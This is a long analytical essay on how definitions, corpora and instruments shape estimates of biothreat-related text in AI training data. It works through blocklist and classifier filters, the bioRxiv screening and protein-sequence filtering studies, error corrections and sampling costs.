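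Reviewers can also use information from outside the paper. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) summarizes existing guidance on what an in-depth dual-use review should consider: how new the information is compared with what is already available, how widely it will spread, whether it applies to other organisms, and how easily someone could misuse it. A reviewer needs to know the earlier literature to judge whether an abstract's claim of novelty is true. At seven of the eight organizations studied in the casebook, reviewers also talk to researchers to collect or clarify information about a project.

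Considering novelty makes sense for a publisher, which can only control the next paper. It is less suitable for a training corpus, where every document that repeats a hazardous detail should count, even if the total is higher than journal reviewers would report.

Human review also has reliability problems. The organizations in the casebook all used qualitative, subjective judgement. None described a standard form for in-depth review, and they found it difficult to explain how those discussions worked. None of the journal counts includes a rate of agreement between reviewers, so there is no human figure to compare with the alpha values for GPT-4.1. When NSABB reconsidered revised versions of the bird flu papers in 2012, it recommended publishing both, but according to Rappert the vote on one of them was 12 to 6, even though the voters were specialists who had studied the paper in detail.

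Lists and close reading can be combined. Greene and colleagues describe list-based screening as fast and easy to apply, but say it often misses unusual cases and tends to let reviewers avoid careful thought. Discussion with researchers handles unusual cases better but takes longer and is hard to standardize. Ting, Caswell and colleagues (2019), at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois, wanted software to recommend papers for review, to speed up the manual screening that journals and funders relied on.

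The bioRxiv study would be a good place to try this, since Sharma and colleagues say they are releasing their prompts, scoring rubrics and annotated dataset. Specialists could read the full text of the 232 flagged papers and of random samples from the 768 that were not flagged and the 50,352 that never matched the list. The flagged papers would give an estimate of precision, and the two samples would give a rough estimate of how many relevant papers the software missed. At least two specialists would need to read each paper independently, because one reader's verdict would be no easier to interpret than one run of GPT-4.1.

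## Counts in web-scale training data and their effect on trained models

Specialists could read the 232 papers that GPT-4.1 flagged on bioRxiv, but a web corpus produces too many flagged documents for any panel to read. The broader of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters flagged about 34.5 million web documents, which would take one person about 66 years to read at one a minute without stopping. Counts at this scale therefore depend entirely on software. Researchers can still check a web-scale filter by training a model on the remaining text and testing what it failed to learn, which nobody has tried with preprints.

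### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text with and without its biothreat material. They started with 409,935,485 documents, about 500 billion tokens, from DCLM, an English-language web collection that its makers had already filtered for quality.

The first stage of their filter is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The team gave 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget corpus to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and asked it to extract scientific terms that seldom appear in general text. The same model then judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, the team kept a term only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances, with general biology papers accounting for the rest. A program flags any document that contains two or more of the surviving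 terms. (One sentence in the paper says "more than two", which would flag fewer documents.)

Many of the terms are ordinary biomedical vocabulary. A random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. The 40% test compared biology papers only with other biology papers, so it could not remove terms that are also common in newspapers. The team had told Llama to leave out words that the Covid-19 pandemic made familiar, such as "coronavirus", but "coronaviruses" still reached the final list. The two-term rule also does not adjust for document length, so a long document is more likely to meet it than a short one on the same subject.

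The second stage is a classifier, which the team built by fine-tuning a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. About a third of these were relevant text: forget papers, rewrites of those papers as articles, lectures or exams, and web pages that Llama had labelled relevant. The classifier scores only the documents that the blocklist has flagged, so it can remove documents from the flagged set but cannot add any. It reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

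The team applied the filter to both phases of training. The annealing data has 89,061,637 documents.

| Filter | Pretraining documents flagged | Annealing documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | Not published | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

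The blocklist flagged only a slightly larger share of the annealing documents than of the web pages, which is surprising because about 35% of the annealing documents are academic papers. Length may be part of the reason. The academic entries are short, and another third of the documents are instruction-following examples that average under 300 tokens, so neither kind has much room for two listed terms.

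### Why the flag rate fell ninefold

The filters behind the 8.42% and 0.94% figures both look for proxy knowledge as the WMDP material represents it. The second figure is lower because its filter adds a second test and requires a fairly high level of confidence from it, not because it uses a narrower idea of hazard.

The two effects can be separated in the annealing data. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 reduced the flag rate from 9.36% to 4.96%, and raising the threshold to 0.5 on the same documents reduced it to 2.02%. The team chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, so the 4.96% rate at least partly reflects a choice about how much text to give up. They do not publish a rate at 0.0105 for the pretraining data, so the ninefold drop there cannot be separated into the same two effects.

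The classifier's score measures how closely a document resembles the relevant training examples, not how dangerous it is. Raising the threshold could therefore keep a harmless review of viral vectors flagged and drop an informal page of practical advice, whereas a narrow uplift definition would include the page and exclude the review.

If anything, the labels behind the classifier make the definition broader. Llama labelled 74,865 web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, and these became the classifier's training and test sets. It was instructed to label borderline texts relevant and to lean towards that label for technical text about Covid-19. The team redacted the list of relevant topics from the published prompt, so outsiders cannot compare that list with the blocklist term by term. Even with these instructions, Llama labelled only 8,538 of the pages (11.4%) relevant, so by its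 labels nearly nine in ten of the blocklist's flags on web pages were mistakes.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier kept 11.2% of the blocklist's flags in the pretraining data, almost the same share. This suggests that the classifier, which was trained on Llama's labels, learned them reasonably well, but it can't show that the labels were right.

### What the accuracy tests covered

The blocklist had already flagged every web page in its test set, so its 98% recall does not account for relevant web pages that don't contain the listed terms.

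The published precision and recall also imply that the blocklist wrongly flagged about 53% of the irrelevant documents in the test set that contained no web pages. It flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the web corpus, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues publish no precision or recall for the classifier, which produced the 0.94% figure, and they did not measure either filter's accuracy on the web corpus.

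They publish twelve documents that the filter removed from the annealing data at the 0.0105 threshold, two chosen at random from each of six sources. Several are plain mistakes: a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, the encyclopedia page about the cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Another mistake is a set of sentences to translate into French, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The classifier learned only from English text, which may explain that error. The rest are medical or biological, on subjects such as Crohn's disease, lung transplants, combinations of antibiotics and the Ebola epidemic.

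None of the twelve documents would give an attacker any obvious help. Two documents per source are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the team chose equal numbers from sources of very different sizes. The sample also doesn't cover the stricter filter, so no examples from the 0.94% have been published. A few hundred randomly chosen documents with expert labels would be more useful for interpreting that figure than another benchmark score.

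### What the models failed to learn

O'Brien and colleagues tested each model on two versions of WMDP-Bio. One is the reduced set of 868 multiple-choice questions described earlier. The other has 1,076 questions in a completion format, in which the answer choices are never shown to the model together. The team calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Guessing would yield 25% on either version.

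The paper does not report scores for the model trained at the 0.5 threshold, which EleutherAI lists in its model card *deep ignorance unfiltered*. Scores for that model do appear in a table that nielsr, a staff member of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replaced in an edit to the project's documentation. The table's figures for the unfiltered model match those in the paper, but the current documentation may differ, so the scores for the 0.5 threshold deserve a little caution.

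| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Classifier at 0.5 | Classifier at 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 55.83% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Classifier at 0.0105 | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Blocklist alone | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |
| Blocklist alone | Classifier at 0.0105 | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
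| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |

Averaged over the two tests, the blocklist reduced the score by 9.8 points and the classifier at 0.5 reduced it by 6.0. The classifier had about three fifths of the effect while removing a ninth as many web pages (0.94% versus 8.42%). This is good evidence that it concentrated on the right documents, at least as WMDP-Bio defines them. But it also left in some text that helped the model answer the questions, so not all of the extra pages the blocklist removed were mistakes.

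The differences between the other four filters are small, and each row describes only one trained model. The scores for general performance give some idea of the noise. Their average combines four benchmarks, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage of fiction. The LAMBADA score rose from 47% to 54% when the team combined the blocklist in pretraining with the classifier in annealing. There is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would make a model better at fiction, so much of that rise is probably chance or a side effect of other changes in the data. For instance, the team replaced the annealing documents that the classifier removed in that run with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same.

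Filtering did little damage to general knowledge, but the tests provide less evidence about virology. The separate check on harmless biology used only high-school and college questions from MMLU. It excluded MMLU's virology questions because they overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. This is reasonable for measuring unrelated biology, but an over-broad filter would be expected to do the most harm to knowledge of virology.

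Filtering did more than suppress the models' answers. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 further steps on the forget corpus, they still showed less knowledge of it than models given other safeguards and then the same further training. In an open-book test of 1,000 questions, however, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore lose much less from filtering than the scores suggest.

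### One definition in every role

This experiment used the same collection of papers at almost every stage. The collection supplied the blocklist's terms, the classifier's main examples, and the text for the further training. The WMDP-Bio questions came from papers in the collection, and the open-book questions came from its abstracts. Cost is one reason for this reuse. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and questions.

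When a filter and a test use the same definition of biothreat text, a lower score cannot show that the removed documents were hazardous. If a team defined biothreat text as anything about bees, built a blocklist from beekeeping manuals and tested its models on beekeeping, the scores would also fall. WMDP-Bio is a far better definition because specialists chose its topics, but the evidence for it has to come from their judgement, not from the filtering result.

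O'Brien and colleagues argue that the fall to near-chance scores suggests high recall. This is reasonable for the material the questions cover, but a relevant document on a subject that no question covers could stay in the corpus without affecting any score. They also acknowledge that they did not try to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge, and instead used performance on WMDP-Bio as their target.

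The choice of training data strengthens the effect. The team included more scientific text in the annealing mixture than a comparable open model uses, so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and the filters would have something to remove. The annealing flag rates of 2% to 9% may therefore not be typical of other developers' data.

### Anthropic's comparison of detection methods

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had what they needed to compare definitions directly. They report trying six methods of finding harmful text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but list five, two of them in two versions.

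- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- A much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written constitution in its prompt. A second version of the constitution covered a different aspect of these weapons.
- A comparison between an ordinary model and one specialized in harmful text. If the specialized model finds a document much more predictable, the document counts as harmful. The team specialized the model in one version by fine-tuning and in the other by putting harmful documents in its prompt.
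- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words.
- A list of names associated with these weapons, scored by how densely they occur in a document.

These resemble the definitions already discussed. The list of names works like an agent list, but it scores density instead of presence, which avoids penalizing long documents. The specialized model measures resemblance to examples, as the WMDP approach does. The constitution states in words what to restrict. If the team had run all of them over one corpus and published how many documents each flagged, that would have been the best available evidence on how much the definition matters.

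Instead, the published comparison uses the synthetic documents mentioned earlier. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions, and the ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The classifiers' high F1 scores therefore show only that they can distinguish answers to one benchmark from answers to the other. That is probably much easier than sorting web pages, where the harmless text includes news about weapons and research on the same pathogens.

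Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small fine-tuned classifier did the scanning. Adding the list of names to it made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained them. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse. Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because harm is too nuanced to specify in a prompt, and a model learns it better from examples. If they are right, a written definition may need a set of worked examples before two analysts can apply it the same way.

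Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. The questions came from WMDP, which covers biology and chemistry but has no radiological or nuclear section, so the experiment did not test the filter's effect on those two topics, which make up half of its subject.

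Anthropic probably knows roughly what share of documents its filter removed, because it gave both models the same number of training examples by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. It did not publish that share, and readers cannot infer it from the fall in accuracy. By the same measure, the classifier at 0.5 in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment produced a 28% reduction on multiple-choice questions, and the blocklist alone produced 42%. Those filters removed 0.94% and 8.42% of documents, but Anthropic's share need not fall between these figures, because the corpora, models and questions all differ. Anthropic's share would also cover four kinds of weapon, of which biological weapons are only one.

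Chen and colleagues read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. They do not say how many they read or how many had been flagged by mistake, so the check is encouraging but cannot be used to estimate precision.

### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found no figure for the share of training data filtered out, either in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, or in documents from Google, Meta and Anthropic.

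Newer documentation is not always more informative. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its safety section says the company filtered the pretraining data "for harmful content". The details that follow cover duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and personal information. The company plans to use detection tailored to individual harms on future training data. The report does not give the amount of text that any of these safety filters removed.

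Despite the omission, Reflection AI did evaluate whether the finished model could assist with biological weapons. The omission shows that a corpus can be described as "filtered for harmful content" even if nobody specifically removed biothreat text from it. Without a definition, such a description isn't evidence that biothreat text became any less prevalent.

Companies may have a good reason not to publish the terms or examples they use, since a detailed list could direct people to hazardous material. Publishing a flag rate carries little of that risk. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed, but they still published the percentages, the corpus size and a sample of the blocklist.

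### Raw counts instead of prevalence

A count may also be a better measure than a percentage. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. They searched it for slurs, obscenities and 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons. They reported counts instead of prevalence because earlier research suggests that how well a model learns and memorizes something depends on how often it appears, not on its share of the text.

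If one corpus has 1,000 relevant documents among 100 million and another has 1,000 among a billion, the prevalence is ten times lower in the second. But one training pass over either corpus exposes a model to the same number of relevant documents, so the raw count is the better measure of what a model could learn. A developer deciding whether to filter also needs the percentage, which shows how much of the corpus the filter would remove.

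Raw counts can also mislead when duplicates are removed before counting. The makers of one part of the Apertus data had deliberately restored up to eight copies of good documents, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that about 68% of that part consisted of duplicates. The index they describe keeps only one copy of each document, so it counts how many different documents contain a term, which can be much lower than the number of times the model encounters it. This weakens their reason for choosing raw counts, at least for the European languages in that part.

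The searches found 2.96 million English documents with at least one of the 17 chemical terms. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues do not give the number of English documents they searched, but their indexing speed and time imply about 5.3 billion in the main English collection, which would make the prevalence roughly 0.06%. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 150 times as large a share, even though it required two terms instead of one. The comparison is loose because the subjects and corpora differ, but the blocklist's 6,178 terms have many more chances to match than the 17 chemical terms.

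Even the short list mostly matches harmless text. Its highest counts are for common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that most mentions of these are unrelated to making weapons. The rarer terms are more informative because they have few other uses, and they also appear in substantial numbers outside English. An English blocklist applied to a multilingual corpus would miss many such documents, so its count would be too low under any definition.

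## How much of the spread comes from definition

O'Brien and colleagues ran a blocklist over web documents and flagged 8.42% of them. In the bioRxiv study by Sharma and colleagues, an estimated 0.06% of preprints met all three groups of criteria. The first figure is about 145 times the second. The two studies differed in definition, but also in corpus, unit of text, instrument and error rate. Arithmetic can partly separate these causes.

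### Splitting a ratio into factors

Suppose an analyst starts with one estimate, *p*₀, and changes the five components one at a time until reaching the other estimate, *p*₅. The ratio between the two is

*p*₀/*p*₅ = (*p*₀/*p*₁) × (*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*p*₂/*p*₃) × (*p*₃/*p*₄) × (*p*₄/*p*₅)

Each bracket is the factor for one component. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the factors always multiply to the full ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

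log(*p*₀/*p*₅) = log(*p*₀/*p*₁) + log(*p*₁/*p*₂) + … + log(*p*₄/*p*₅)

In base-10 logarithms, a tenfold factor contributes 1, or one order of magnitude, and a hundredfold factor contributes 2. A component's share of the gap is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the whole gap. A component that made the gap smaller has a factor below 1, and so a negative logarithm.

The published figures do not allow all five steps, but they allow three.

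| Step | From | To | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web blocklist to preprint word list | 8.42% | 4.48% | 1.9 | 0.27 | 13% |
| Word list to any of the 17 criteria | 4.48% | 1.04% | 4.3 | 0.63 | 29% |
| Any criterion to all three groups | 1.04% | 0.06% | 17.8 | 1.25 | 58% |
| Whole gap | 8.42% | 0.06% | 145 | 2.16 | 100% |

The last step changes only the rule for combining criteria, while the papers, the judge and the scoring threshold stay the same. That change makes an 18-fold difference, or 58% of the gap. The middle step changes the definition from naming a listed agent to meeting a criterion, but it also replaces a word search with GPT-4.1. If that whole step counts as definition, the last two steps together make a 77-fold difference, or 87% of the gap. Definition therefore accounts for roughly 58% to 87% of the gap, depending on how much of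 the middle step's effect comes from the change in definition.

These shares apply only on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the same steps would account for 12% to 53% of the gap, because most of the 8.36 points disappear before the last step. The logarithmic scale suits the question better because a fall from 1.04% to 0.06% leaves only a small fraction of the documents previously counted, while an equal fall from 8.42% to 7.44% would hardly change anyone's view of the corpus.

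The calculation is an illustration, not a general result. O'Brien and colleagues searched whole web pages, while Sharma and colleagues searched and scored only titles and abstracts, which have less room for a relevant term. Also, no policy uses the overlap of all three groups as a definition. If the narrow definition were "any governance criterion" (0.24% of preprints), the full gap would be 35-fold and definition's share would be 41% to 82%.

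The 18-fold step probably includes some error too. If GPT-4.1 recognized each group of criteria 80% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would recognize all three groups in 51% of the papers that meet them. The 13 papers it found would then represent about 25. Definition would explain a ninefold drop, or 44% of the original gap, and missed papers would explain the rest of the step. Nobody has measured these error rates, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

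### Why the order of the steps matters

The factor in the first row of the table is only 1.9, but it could combine two large changes in opposite directions. A biology preprint is much more likely than a web page to name a dangerous pathogen, so moving from the web to bioRxiv should raise the flag rate. Instead the rate falls by almost half, because the search terms also change from a broad blocklist to the official lists. The blocklist probably flags more text because so many of its terms are ordinary medical vocabulary.

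To separate the effect of changing the terms from the effect of changing the corpus, someone would have to run each set of terms on both corpora. Only two of those four results exist. The other two in the table below are invented, although the invented 50% is not far from the share of irrelevant documents that the blocklist flagged in a test set of mostly scientific text.

| Search terms | Web pages | Biology preprints |
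|---|---|---|
| Broad blocklist | 8.42% (measured) | 50% (assumed) |
| Official agent lists | 0.2% (assumed) | 4.48% (measured) |

The size of the drop attributed to the search terms depends on whether an analyst changes the terms or the corpus first. Changing the terms first, on web pages, cuts the share 42-fold, from 8.42% to 0.2%, and moving to preprints then raises it 22-fold, to 4.48%. Moving to preprints first raises the share sixfold, from 8.42% to 50%, and changing the terms then cuts it 11-fold, to the same 4.48%.

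The routes give different results because the factors interact. In this example, switching to the official lists removes a much larger proportion of flagged web pages than of flagged preprints. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the order would not matter.

One solution is to average the logarithms over every possible order, which here gives a factor of about 22. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors, works the same way. Averaging over the 120 possible orders of five components requires estimates for all 32 combinations of old and new components, but the published studies supply only a few.

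The invented figures also show that the range of 58% to 87% is not firm, because it depends on assuming that definition contributed nothing to the first step. If the change of search terms counts as a change of definition, definition's share becomes 136% or 162%, depending on the order, and the change of corpus offsets the excess over 100%. The true web figure for the official lists could be well above or below 0.2%, but it would be easy to obtain, because a program would only have to search for names.

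### Correcting a flag rate for errors

Definition explains almost none of the ninefold gap between O'Brien and colleagues' two web figures, 8.42% and 0.94%, because both filters targeted the same WMDP proxy knowledge. In their annealing data, the blocklist's figure was 4.6 times the strictest filter's. On a log scale, adding the classifier accounts for 41% of that difference and raising its threshold for the other 59%.

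When two instruments apply one definition to one corpus, their flag rates should agree once both have been corrected for errors. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of irrelevant documents that it correctly leaves alone. If the true prevalence is *π*, the flag rate *F* is the sum of the true and false positives:

*F* = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity)

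Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*π* = (*F* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure sensitivity or specificity on the web corpus, so any correction to the 0.94% figure rests on assumptions. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the corrected prevalence is (0.0094 − 0.001)/0.899, or about 0.93%. This is close to the original figure because the missed documents and the false positives nearly balance. With a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected prevalence is (0.0094 − 0.005)/0.895, or about 0.49%. Lowering the assumed specificity by 0.4 percentage points therefore reduces the estimate by about 1.8 million documents in a corpus of 410 million.

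Any assumed specificity below 99.06% must be wrong, because false positives alone would outnumber the flagged documents and the formula would give a negative prevalence.

Measuring a high specificity takes many documents. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a reader would have to check about 100,000 irrelevant documents to find 100 false positives, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of about 10%. These documents must come from the corpus being measured, not from a test set of biology papers.

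An easier method is to estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged documents. Prevalence is then the flag rate times precision divided by recall. Based on Llama's labels, the blocklist's precision on web pages is 11.4%. If the labelled pages are typical of all flagged pages, and the blocklist's 98% recall on the test sets holds for the web, the corrected prevalence is 8.42% × 0.114/0.98, or about 0.98%. This is close to the stricter filter's 0.94%, so errors, as judged by Llama, can explain nearly all of the ninefold gap.

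The stricter filter was trained on Llama's labels, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Still, the agreement suggests that the two flag rates aren't competing estimates of how much proxy knowledge the web contains.

A filter's sensitivity and specificity depend on the definition used to measure them. An analyst could use the same 0.94% flag rate to estimate how many documents meet a narrow uplift definition only if experts had measured the filter's errors against that definition very precisely. Suppose 0.01% of documents truly meet the definition and the filter catches all of them. Its specificity is then about 99.07%. If the experts estimate it at 99.10%, the corrected prevalence is 0.04%, four times too high. If they estimate it at 99.05%, the corrected prevalence is negative. No realistic test could measure specificity that precisely, so to count documents under a narrow definition,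 people have to read the flagged documents and some of the others.

### Nested definitions for protein sequences

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by applying a series of nested definitions to a single collection of protein data. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. The team trained such models on one representative from each group of similar proteins in the UniRef50 database, then repeated the training after removing progressively narrower sets of viral proteins.

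| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.878% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.264% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.113% |

The first figure is 42 times the last. The definition accounts for the entire difference, because the collection and the unit stay the same and no separate judge could add errors. The largest step, a factor of 5.4, comes from adding close relatives, which are proteins that resemble a viral protein but come from other organisms. They make up 82% of the widest set. A definition based on resemblance can cover far more than the examples it was built from, as the WMDP definition does with text.

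Maiwald and colleagues also defined two narrower sets: human-infecting viruses on the US or Australia Group control lists, and influenza A. They trained no models that excluded only these sets, and their table of corpora gives no counts for them. But they tested their other models on proteins from both sets, so their results show which viruses a model handled worse after filtering. The figures below compare a 650-million-parameter model trained without any viral proteins with one trained on everything. The measure is cross-entropy, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a hidden amino acid. Each row excludes the proteins in the rows below it.

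| Test proteins | Rise in cross-entropy | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses that infect eukaryotes | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human-infecting viruses not on a control list | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Control-listed viruses other than influenza A | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

More than four fifths of the loss was in human-infecting viruses that are not on a control list. A rise of 0.361 means the model's typical probability for the correct amino acid fell by about 30%, but for influenza A it fell by less than 1%. Someone who removed all viral proteins and then tested only control-listed viruses would have seen little of the filter's effect.

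Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, explain most of this pattern. In the largest model (3 billion parameters), they accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss among families with enough test sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that the model had become worse at predicting the effects of mutations. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other family, so filtering could reduce performance more there. Because the loss depends partly on what these models were good at, its concentration in one family is weak evidence of which viruses are most dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues stress that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They trained each model only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

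Filters can differ much more in how much they remove than in their effect on a model. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised cross-entropy on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much (0.161 compared with 0.102). O'Brien and colleagues' web filters showed a similar pattern on WMDP-Bio. A developer choosing between two definitions can learn more from comparing their effects than from comparing their flag rates.

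Sequences are easier to classify than prose because each UniRef50 representative is already labelled with the organism it came from. A public database arranges these organisms in a tree, which a program can follow upwards to find out whether a protein is viral. A second database records which hosts a virus infects. Classifying a document, by contrast, can require judging whether it is a news story, how much detail it contains, who might read it and whether it only mentions a virus in passing.

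Some judgement is still involved. "Human-infecting" covers every virus in a family with at least one member that infects people, so a virus found only in mice can count. The team added nine control-list entries by hand because they had no automatic match in the database, and removed one false match. They also added three hantaviruses that cause human disease but have no human host on record. Because the sets are nested, all influenza A proteins count as control-listed, although the official lists cover only certain influenza viruses, such as highly pathogenic bird flu. These choices are easy to report and repeat, which is rarely true of a judgement about whether a page is "actionable".

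Biological data is easy to classify by origin, but this advantage over text would shrink under a definition based on function, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues. No database records what an AI system could learn from a sequence, so classifying biological data by hazard raises many of the same difficulties as classifying text. Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists and policymakers to turn the levels into "objective, readily applicable classifications", but acknowledge that this needs more experiments first.

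### The missing experiment for text

The equivalent experiment for text would take one random sample of web documents and label every document under all four definitions: agent list, dual-use research, resemblance to the WMDP material, and uplift. The corpus and unit would be the same for each definition, so any difference in prevalence would come from the definitions and how readers applied them. Four yes-or-no labels would sort the documents into 16 possible groups, whose sizes would show how much the definitions overlap as well as how much their totals differ. Comparing totals alone would not show the overlap, because two definitions could each cover 1% of the web and have no documents in common.

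The experiment would be more useful if the researchers also ran several instruments on the same sample, such as a blocklist, a trained classifier and a language model judge. Comparing each instrument with the expert labels would give its sensitivity and specificity under each definition, the missing inputs to the Rogan-Gladen correction. Repeating the work on a sample of preprints would replace the invented values in the earlier table with measured ones and show how strongly definition and corpus interact.

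As with the bioRxiv papers, at least two specialists would need to judge each document independently. They should consider the definitions in varying order, so that a yes under one does not routinely lead to a yes under the next. A program could apply the agent list to the whole corpus without specialists. Publishing the 16 totals would not require publishing the documents, some of which might be dangerous to point out.

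No published study appears to have done this with web text. Marshall and colleagues come close to crossing two definitions, using BioTIER's risk sets and select-agent tags, but they applied them to questions rather than a corpus. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a system that filters CORD-19, a large collection of papers on coronaviruses and related subjects. It also compares three levels of keyword strictness, but on 60 chatbot prompts, half of them harmful, rather than on the papers. Chen and colleagues published a comparison of detection methods only for synthetic documents.

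### How many documents it would take

Cost may be one reason nobody has done the experiment. If *n* is the number of documents in a simple random sample and *p* is the prevalence, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

A sample of *n* documents at prevalence *p* should contain about *np* relevant ones, and a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 of them. At a prevalence of 1%, that means sampling about 10,000 documents. At 0.01%, a plausible order of magnitude for a narrow uplift definition, it means sampling about a million. A specialist who read one document a minute would need more than eight years of full-time work to get through them, and a second independent reader would need the same. The 95% interval would still run from about 0.008% to 0.012%.

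Stratified sampling reduces the work by concentrating on the part of the corpus where relevant documents are most likely to be. O'Brien and colleagues' filters already divide their web corpus into three parts, or strata. The classifier flags 0.94% of documents, the blocklist alone flags another 7.48%, and neither flags the remaining 91.58%. Readers label a random sample from each stratum, and the analyst weights each result by the stratum's share of the corpus:

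*p̂* = *W*₁*p̂*₁ + *W*₂*p̂*₂ + *W*₃*p̂*₃

The most efficient sample size for each stratum is proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *W* is the stratum's share of the corpus and *p* is its prevalence. Suppose that 0.01% of the corpus is relevant, and that the three strata contain 90%, 8% and 2% of the relevant documents. That split is fairly optimistic for an uplift definition, because the filters were built to find WMDP-like text.

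| Stratum | Share of corpus | Assumed share of relevant documents | Prevalence in stratum | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 0.94% | 90% | 0.96% | 27,800 |
| Flagged by the blocklist only | 7.48% | 8% | 0.011% | 23,500 |
| Not flagged | 91.58% | 2% | 0.0002% | 41,200 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | 92,500 |

The total is about an eleventh of what a simple random sample would need for the same standard error, and one person could read it in roughly nine months. Nearly half of that effort would go into documents that neither filter flagged, and readers would probably find no relevant ones among them.

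If readers found no relevant documents among 41,200 unflagged ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 41,200, the 95% upper bound. Unflagged documents make up 91.58% of the corpus, so the relevant ones among them could amount to 0.0067% of all documents, two thirds of the prevalence the study set out to measure. To show that they add less than 0.001%, readers would need to check about 275,000 unflagged documents without finding a relevant one. The full sample would then be about 326,000 documents, a third the size of a million-document random sample but far larger than the formula gives.

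A language model could further reduce the reading by scoring the unflagged documents and sending the most suspicious ones to specialists. This adds another stratum, and it helps only if the model detects relevant documents that the filters miss. A model trained to identify hazards using the same WMDP papers would probably miss the same documents.
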